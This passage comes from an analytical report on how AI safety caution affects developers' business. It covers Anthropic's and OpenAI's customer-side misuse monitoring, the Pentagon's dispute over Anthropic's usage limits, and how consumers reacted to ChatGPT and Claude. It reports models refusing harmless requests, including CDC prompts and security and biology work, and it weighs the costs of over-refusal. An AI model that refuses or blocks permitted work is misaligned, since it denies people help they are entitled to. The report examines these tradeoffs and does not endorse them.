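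But OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that single requests reveal too little, and it announced its own system, Private Safety Processing, for monitoring several requests together, so it was not simply cutting a safeguard to win sales. On 1 September, less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and offered eligible customers zero data retention until the system was ready. Anthropic had consulted many customers on the design, so it had probably started before OpenAI's announcement. But the competition may have led it to announce the system sooner or offer more generous terms in the meantime.

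### Moving the records to the customer

Both systems are based on the idea that the developer needs software that can examine many conversations together, but doesn't need to hold those conversations or have its employees read them.

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer stores its prompts and outputs in its own account with a cloud provider, and controls the encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Automated systems examine a moving window of recent activity for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. If they find any, they create a report for the customer's security team. According to Pogorelec, these reports contain no prompts or responses, so the team can load them into its usual security software without copying sensitive text.

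The cloud provider runs the monitoring for Claude on Amazon Bedrock and for the version of Claude that Google manages, and the data never leaves that provider's environment. In every case, Anthropic promises that its employees can't read the conversations and that it won't use them for training.

OpenAI's system also stores data with the customer, but less of it. According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide from the consultancy Convective, the system saves an exchange only if a safety filter refers it or a sampling rule selects it. Even under "zero retention", it encrypts these exchanges and puts them in the customer's storage for 30 days, and the customer may not delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps only an index and a reference to where each record is stored. The exception is images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps so that staff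 can review and report them.

| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing, with zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer | The customer |
| Who investigates an alert | Anthropic's reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What the developer's staff may read | Flagged conversations | No conversations | The type and severity of an alert, but no conversations |

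Both developers kept exceptions. OpenAI's documentation allows it to remove zero data retention from specific customers after written notice. It may also let staff read content flagged by its filters if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. OpenAI can therefore impose something like Anthropic's June rule on a customer it has reason to worry about, without imposing it on every bank and hospital.

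The new arrangements still have drawbacks for customers. Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, but cloud providers charge for storing and moving the data. Customers who use the system also can't submit large batches of requests for later processing, and those who use their own encryption keys lose a feature that makes a Fable model's answers follow a fixed format.

Customers also have to deal with the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. This could be a lot of work because serious misuse is rare, so most alerts could be false. Suppose a bank has 1 million sessions a month, ten of which involve real misuse. If the monitor catches nine of those and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless sessions, the bank gets about 1,000 false alarms. At 15 minutes each, its staff would spend about 250 hours a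 month clearing them.

### How much had arrived by December

Both systems were in use by December 2026, but neither was available to everyone. According to Convective, OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September. OpenAI now offers its system to customers it has approved for zero data retention, according to its documentation. Anthropic's system entered public beta in late November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). It worked on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with support for Microsoft's still to come.

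In early December, 30-day storage was still the default for every Fable model, including Fable 5.2, and only eligible organisations could avoid it. Headlines saying Anthropic had dropped its retention rule therefore overstated the change. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* noted that the rule also still applied to subscribers who weren't enterprise customers.

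Anthropic's *Covered Models* limited the temporary exemption to customers' internal business applications, though some companies that build products on Claude could extend it to their own customers by agreement. Anthropic could also change or withdraw the exemption. A large bank with a team of lawyers could probably obtain and manage these arrangements, but a small law firm with equally confidential files might not qualify.

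### Did safety itself cost Anthropic customers?

The fifth premise fails in its simple form, because customers did not reward Anthropic for a safeguard that mainly protected other people. Some kept the model away from their work, and Anthropic made exceptions after enough of them complained. Customers didn't leave the company in large numbers. Its adoption share on Ramp rose in July, and customers could keep using older Claude models without storage. But Anthropic lost sales of its best and most expensive model.

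Most of the resistance, however, seems to have been to how Anthropic provided the safeguard. Customers objected to another company holding and reading their data. Many of the same companies then helped design a system that monitors their activity for much the same purpose. The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks, was one of the groups Anthropic consulted. Wells Fargo said it had helped shape the safeguards because its industry needed them.

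Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and it is easy to praise a free system. But these companies also had a reason to want the monitoring, which can catch a thief using a bank's stolen credentials or one of the bank's own agents breaking into a database it has no permission to use. Once the bank held the data and received the alerts, monitoring meant to protect others largely protected the bank too.

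The new design probably protects outsiders less in one respect, because it relies on the customer to act on alerts. A bank's security team will want to know if an employee uses Claude to prepare an attack, but alerting the company doesn't help the victims if the company itself is behind the attack or its security team ignores the alerts. Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers could have read the flagged conversations. OpenAI at least receives the type and severity of each alert and can act on them. Anthropic can reduce the danger by choosing carefully which organisations are eligible.

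Anthropic also relaxed the safeguard for some customers before its replacement was ready. In August it called storage essential for detecting attacks that span several requests, but within about three weeks it was letting eligible customers use Fable models without it. Its filters still checked each request, and the exempted businesses may have posed little risk. Even so, for nearly three months Anthropic exempted these customers from a safeguard it had considered worth losing sales for. This shifted part of the burden from Anthropic, which had stood to lose sales, to anyone an undetected attack might have harmed.

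Some of the safeguard's drawbacks are harder to fix through better design. Moving the records to a hospital's own cloud satisfies its lawyers, but it doesn't help its biologists when the filter sends a harmless question to Opus 4.8. Only a more accurate filter would help them. Until Anthropic has one, it must either block some legitimate work or let through more of the requests the filter is meant to stop.

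## Governments as buyers: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic relaxed its storage rule after banks and hospitals objected. Earlier in 2026 it had refused to give way to a more powerful customer, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration now calls the Department of War. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic's terms forbade two uses. When Anthropic wouldn't lift those bans, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and began removing Claude from its systems.

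### What the terms forbade

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic loosened its usual terms for them, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

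In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept, or the Pentagon would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

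### The model and the supplier's limits

A buyer can like how a model behaves and still reject its developer's limits on its use. Claude Gov, the version of Claude that the Pentagon used, was already less restrictive than the one Anthropic sells to businesses.

| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains it to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic trains it as a separate model for national security users |
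| Live safeguards | Detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy | Full list of forbidden uses | Shorter list, which includes the two disputed uses |

The two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

The Pentagon had few complaints about the model itself. Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and government lawyers later conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the negotiations over restrictions, its government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance.

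Claude's caution did affect one government customer in 2025, when the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the CDC to adapt the model to its needs. A developer can fix a problem like that and keep the customer, because both want the model to help with legitimate work. The Pentagon and Anthropic, however, disagreed about who should decide which work was legitimate.

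### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon argued that the government should decide how to use AI within the law. Congress and the courts limit what the military may do, and voters can replace the politicians in charge but not Amodei. A company that forbids a lawful use puts its own judgment above theirs. If every supplier did this, commanders would have to check each operation against many companies' differing rules. Amodei publicly accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

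Limits can also create uncertainty in an emergency. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander under missile attack may not have time to call. Thayer (2026) made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

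Michael also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked the incident to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the contractor's use of Claude.

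Anthropic can't alter a model already running on military systems, but the Pentagon will need newer models, and it fears Anthropic's control over how they are trained. Judges on the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, took this concern seriously. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every developer's models are unpredictable, so the Pentagon's case against Anthropic in particular depended on how far it trusted the company.

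Even a small chance of losing a supplier can outweigh the benefit of a better product. Suppose Claude is worth $50 million a year more to a defence ministry than the best alternative, but losing it suddenly during a war would cost $2 billion. The ministry should choose the alternative if it thinks the chance of such a loss is above 2.5% a year. If keeping a second model ready cut the cost to $200 million, the ministry could accept a chance of up to 25%. The Pentagon has since adopted this precaution, announcing that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (quoted in Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*).

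### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic argued that it knew best what its product could not safely do. It didn't think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also believed that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a government could use them without breaking the law.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons would weaken as models became more reliable, but its objection to mass surveillance would not, because more capable models would make such surveillance easier. Anthropic also said that giving up limits it considered essential would betray the company's founding purpose, an objection that better technology wouldn't remove.

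Anthropic added that it had been open about its terms. The Pentagon had accepted the two bans for about two years, granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and tested each new model before using it. A supplier planning sabotage would be unlikely to state its objections in a contract. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon has the stronger case that it doesn't have to buy a product with these limits. Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for Anthropic in California, accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. Its case for punishing Anthropic beyond ending the purchase is much weaker. The Pentagon treated Claude as essential to national security when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but as a danger when it issued the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation,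 Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### What contractors may still do

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's suppliers from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then issued formal orders under two laws.

| Measure | What it meant for contractors | Position by late November 2026 |
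|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement | They could do no business with Anthropic, even outside military work | Lin blocked it on 26 March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August |
| Designation under Section 3252, a procurement law | They could not use Anthropic's products in national security systems they supplied | Lin blocked it in March and set it aside in August |
| Exclusion under a 2018 supply-chain security law | They may not use Claude for Pentagon work | In force, after the D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September |

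An aircraft manufacturer, for example, might use Claude to design a fighter jet for the Pentagon and to write software for civilian airliners. Hegseth's announcement forbade both uses. The measure still in force restricts only Claude's use in Pentagon work, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explained. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported the wider ban.

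The two courts reached different results partly because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that openly insisting on contract terms did not fit that description. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao held that this requires no bad motive, so Anthropic's training of new versions could count as manipulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Henderson as saying the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

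The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, which affects how much of the damage to attribute to Anthropic's safety limits. Lin found that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism. If so, a company that kept the same limits but said less might have lost the contract but escaped the wider penalties. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, which would make the exclusion a direct result of the company's safety limits.

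On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

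### What the dispute cost

Anthropic's direct loss was small relative to its revenue. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. If the Pentagon had spent the full amount evenly, Anthropic would have received $75 million in the first nine months of 2026, roughly 0.2% of its revenue of about $33.1 billion for that period.

The potential loss of business from contractors was much larger. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If its fourth-quarter revenue matched the third quarter's, its 2026 revenue would be about $50 billion, and a $3 billion loss would be around 6% of that.

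Anthropic had a reason to stress the damage because it was seeking an injunction, though the government offered no evidence against the estimate. The estimate also assumed that the broadest measures would stay in force, but Lin blocked them after four weeks. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the remaining exclusion and described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

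More than 100 enterprise customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. One partner with an Anthropic contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that companies had ended contracts and frozen partnerships. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned in its S-1 of "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the litigation ends, and said customers might demand extra contractual protections.

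These losses were too small to stop Anthropic from growing. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, while the remaining exclusion stayed in force. It might have grown faster without the dispute. But the refusal may also have won it customers, including consumers, so the net cost could be smaller than the business it lost.

### Who took the work

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". As a competitor, Amodei was not a neutral judge of the contract, but Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so the companies that replaced Anthropic presumably accepted one. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that they had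 never raised Anthropic's concerns.

The Pentagon took months to move off Anthropic's products, even with the defence secretary's support. In early March its chief information officer ordered officials to remove them within 180 days, or by early September. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. On 10 September, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic. The next day, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described plans to finish that move by October and the first wide use of advanced models adapted for the military. The delay suggests that Claude was hard to replace, though ordinary bureaucracy may have caused some of it.

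The exclusion can also discourage other developers from setting limits, because the Pentagon penalized Anthropic on top of the business it lost to less restrictive rivals. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, perhaps because their employers could face the same choice.

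### Other public buyers

Many US agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, dropped Claude at about the same time. They were following the president's order, so their decisions are little evidence of what each agency wanted and are better counted as one decision. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency (part of the Pentagon) and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model by around mid-April. They probably wanted its cybersecurity skills more than its caution, but Anthropic's restraint evidently didn't put them off.

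Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and the former defence secretary Leon Panetta also disagreed with Hegseth and filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Pentagon itself demands many safeguards to protect it as a buyer. Before it approves a new Claude model, its staff and outside cloud providers test the model's security and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models.

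Constantin (2026) argued in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute could not have taken this shape in Europe. The EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely, so it doesn't settle how a European defence ministry should treat a supplier's limits. But it will affect civilian public buyers. A state university that uses AI to mark exams, for example, will have to follow the postponed rules for high-risk systems once they take effect. It will then have a legal reason to choose a system its staff can check and overrule, even if a less careful one would be cheaper.

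## How consumers respond to caution

Companies and ministries choose models for other people to use, while consumers choose for themselves and can delete an app as soon as it annoys them. If consumers punish caution, a developer that sells to both groups may lose in one market what it gains in the other. Consumers have complained about caution. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it admitted that its earlier models had often refused harmless requests. The loudest protests since then have been about ChatGPT, but many of the users who protested were angry about something other than caution.

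### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that called the change a bait-and-switch. The poster said GPT-4o's warmth had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying users. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities.

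Subscribers complained less about refusals than about losing a familiar product without warning. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model. A biotech firm would have a similar complaint if an upgrade broke its software. OpenAI responded partly by making ChatGPT more predictable. It began showing users which model was answering, and Altman promised plenty of notice before removing GPT-4o again, as VentureBeat reported.

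Caution is hard to separate completely from style. For example, a model that agrees less readily with a distressed person may be safer but may also seem colder.

The headline of Ticong (2025), *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, suggests that some people stopped paying, but OpenAI has not said how many. Few people seem to have stayed attached to the old model. OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day in January 2026. Even if that is 0.1% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, it is only 900,000 people, equal to just under 2% of its 50 million subscribers. But OpenAI published the figure to justify retiring GPT-4o, and some people who liked the model may have stuck with the default. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days after announcing the date.

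### Stricter models for sensitive chats

Caution played a larger part in the next protest. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that could send messages about sensitive or emotional topics to a stricter model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system judged each message separately and switched models only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had first described the system as a safeguard for people in acute distress, a much narrower group than users who raise emotional topics.

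Paying users objected that they had chosen one model and received another, and they had no way to turn the switching off. One of them, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, objected to the caution itself, arguing that adults should be able to choose a model to suit their own tolerance for risk. The same user also complained of "silent overrides", which is an objection about predictability.

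If OpenAI had shown a notice at every switch, as Anthropic later did when it switched a request from Claude Fable 5 to an older model, any remaining anger would have been about the caution itself.

The extra care did have benefits. On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that this work made the model's responses 65–80% less likely to fall short of the company's standards for conversations with people in distress. OpenAI set the standards and measured the results itself, but a reduction that large is probably real.

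Most users would never notice the benefit of a stricter model. Suppose 1,000 people discuss a painful subject with ChatGPT and ten of them are in danger. A stricter model might help those ten a great deal and mildly irritate the other 990. Complaints would then greatly outnumber thanks, even if the model's strictness did far more good than harm.

### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

In October 2025 Altman promised to loosen ChatGPT's restrictions for adults, including by allowing erotica. Some consumers disliked this too. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes him defending the decision against criticism.

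OpenAI had planned to launch ChatGPT's "adult mode" in December but delayed it twice. It announced the second delay in March 2026, saying other improvements had higher priority, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributed the decision to objections from staff, investors and advisors. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do.

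OpenAI had also promised less controversial changes. In January 2026 it said it was working on needless refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses", which users had complained about. It had also begun estimating users' ages in most markets to treat adults and minors differently. OpenAI would have had less reason to do this work if it thought annoying, cautious replies didn't hurt its business. But because the adult mode never launched, nobody knows how many people would have paid for it or how many would have left because of it.

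### Did users leave?

ChatGPT's weekly users grew about 50%, from more than 800 million in October 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026. The protests didn't stop this growth, but it slowed for much of that time.

| Date | Users announced by OpenAI | Approximate gain per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | |
| August 2025 | 700 million | 50 million |
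| October 2025 | 800 million | 50 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | 20 million |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | 20 million |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million or more |

The 2025 figures come from Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*, the next two from CTV News, and the last from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The final jump is suspiciously large, and OpenAI may have counted more products than before, since it described the 1.2 billion as its "collective" weekly users. All the figures include people who use ChatGPT at work.

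The loss of GPT-4o had no visible effect on growth, since ChatGPT kept gaining about 50 million users a month between August and October. Growth slowed after the routing system arrived. At the earlier rate, ChatGPT would have had about 1.03 billion weekly users by late February, 130 million more than it did. That difference is a generous upper limit on how many users the added caution could have lost ChatGPT by then, because growth was bound to slow at some point and competition was getting stronger. The Information reported in July that ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had planned.

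If caution drove people away, they should have moved to less restrictive chatbots. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), from the app analytics firm Apptopia, estimates each app's share of the people in the US who use a leading chatbot app on a given day. ChatGPT's share fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while Google Gemini's rose from about 13% to 25%. Gemini benefits from coming with Android phones and Google's search engine. Fortune (2026) reported a similar change on the web, where visits to Gemini rose 28% in December and visits to ChatGPT fell by nearly 6%.

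xAI's Grok is better evidence for a penalty on caution. It has a reputation for being permissive, and Apptopia found that its share rose from 8% in September to more than 15% in February. But few of those new users seem to have come from ChatGPT. The proportion of people using both apps was flat in the first five months of 2026, according to Apptopia's June brief, and Grok's share had already begun to fall by March. Some consumers may well prefer a looser chatbot, but Google took far more of ChatGPT's share.

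Complaints are also a poor guide to lost revenue because most users pay nothing. About 50 million of OpenAI's 900 million weekly users, fewer than 6%, were subscribers. Losing a million subscribers would cut OpenAI's subscriptions by 2%, while losing a million free users would reduce its advertising revenue somewhat but also save computing power. Many of the GPT-4o protesters were paying customers, which may be why OpenAI restored the model within days.

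### Claude's rise after the Pentagon dispute

The best evidence that consumers reward restraint is the rise in Claude downloads after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published daily estimates from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. US downloads of Claude rose by 37% on 27 February and by another 51% the next day, more than doubling in two days. Claude reached first place in Apple's US app store on 28 February, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

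On 28 February, just after OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, US uninstalls of ChatGPT were almost four times as high as the day before, and one-star reviews were nearly nine times as high. But ChatGPT's daily US users were only 2% below the previous week's level. Uninstalls can quadruple with little effect on the number of users if very few people normally uninstall the app.

Claude was growing before the dispute. Anthropic ran Super Bowl adverts criticising OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, and Claude entered the US app store's top ten on 13 February, according to 9to5Mac. By 22 February it had apparently dropped out of the top 20, so the adverts alone probably wouldn't have taken it to first place a week later.

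| Month | Claude's share of daily US chatbot app users | Claude's US downloads |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.3% | |
| February 2026 | About 4% | About 2.5 million |
| March 2026 | 10% | 7.4 million |
| April 2026 | 13.1% | |
| July 2026 | 16.6% | 3.6 million |
| August 2026 | 14.4% | 3.2 million |

These are Apptopia's estimates, and the February and July downloads are calculated from the changes it reported. The group of apps it compares has varied, so the shares are only roughly comparable. Downloads peaked in March, but daily users peaked in June, according to Apptopia's September brief. By August, Claude's daily users had fallen by about an eighth from that peak, though its share was still well above its March level. The surge therefore lasted months longer than the news. Many of the people who installed Claude during the dispute must have kept using it or told others about it,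 and by then they were presumably judging the product more than the company's politics.

Most of Claude's US app users didn't give up ChatGPT. In May, 65.8% of them also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January. Most of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also pay OpenAI. Installing a second free app is an easy way to show approval. Claude's revenue from app subscriptions is better evidence that users would give something up, and it rose by about 60% over the first two days of the surge.

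Even those subscribers were rewarding restraint that did not affect their own use. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons restrict the Pentagon in order to protect other people. A student who asks Claude for help with an essay gets the same answer with or without those limits. ChatGPT's routing system, by contrast, interfered with users' own conversations. Consumers may like a company with principles as long as the resulting restrictions fall on someone else.

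### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, most of which other users created. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, alleging that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide because of his intense relationships with its chatbots. Other families later sued too, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

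Users didn't abandon Character.AI, although its bankruptcy looks like a market punishing a careless developer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that state attorneys general put the product's monthly users at more than 20 million shortly after the filing. The statistics site DemandSage gives a peak of 28 million in mid-2024, before Garcia sued, and attributes the decline to better and cheaper rivals.

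Users didn't visibly punish Character.AI for becoming more careful. In October 2025, it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations by 25 November (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*, 2025). Monthly visits to its website rose from 185.5 million in October to 194.4 million in January. However, visits don't measure how long people stayed, and some children may have lied about their age.

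The pressure on Character.AI came mainly from courts and regulators. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". But the company also said its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). Safer chatbots might have saved it some legal fees but wouldn't have made it profitable.

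Bankruptcy also limits how much the law can make companies pay for carelessness. If a company causes $500 million of harm but has only $50 million to pay its victims and other creditors, its owners escape at least nine-tenths of the cost. A start-up with little to lose therefore has less reason to be careful than a company the size of Google.

### Why consumers and companies might differ

Consumers experience every needless refusal themselves but get little of the benefit when a safeguard prevents harm to other people. In a company, employees run into the refusals, but the company faces the lawsuit if the model causes harm, and the person who chooses the model may hear only the loudest complaints.

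Suppose a filter blocks 20 harmless requests per user each year, and each costs the user $1 in time and irritation. It also prevents an average of $50 of harm per user. At a company, $30 of that would have fallen on the company and $20 on outsiders. When the user is a consumer, only $2 would have fallen on the user and the rest on outsiders. (All the figures are invented.)

| Who chooses | Burden they take into account | Avoided harm they take into account | Decision |
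|---|---|---|---|
| A consumer | $20 | $2 | Avoid the filter |
| A company's compliance officer | $5 | $30 | Keep the filter |
| A programmer at the same company | $20 | $3 | Avoid the filter |

The filter is worth having overall because it prevents $50 of harm at a cost of $20, but only the officer would choose it. The officer hears about only a quarter of the irritation, while the programmer feels all of it and expects to share only a tenth of the company's loss. The same answering rule distinguished the bookshop from the bank, but here it applies to people who bear different parts of the cost.

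This explanation doesn't fit ChatGPT's routing system as well, because that safeguard mainly protects users themselves. Most people who resented it presumably thought they were in no danger, and most of them were probably right. Those who were in danger may not have recognised it. When the user is a child, a parent may want the safeguard far more than the child does.

### Where the contrast breaks down

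Developers and security researchers inside companies often react like consumers because they encounter refusals directly, and their legitimate work can look a lot like an attack. Fable 5's filter, for example, interrupted both security and biology work. They can also influence what their employers buy, since companies often pay for tools that individual staff adopted first. A bank's compliance department may want more caution while its security team wants less. Nobody has published figures on how often such teams change models because of refusals.

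Some enterprise buyers also choose models to suit consumers' tastes. A start-up that builds a companion app on another developer's model will lose subscribers if the model lectures them. It may want a less cautious model than many consumers would choose for themselves, because its revenue depends on how long people keep talking to the app.

Like banks, the consumers who objected to GPT-4o's removal and to silent switching were asking for a stable product and notice of changes. OpenAI has been more willing to give these to businesses. When it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it kept the model available through the API for the time being. Companies could therefore keep using it in their products, while ChatGPT subscribers who relied on it had to find a replacement.
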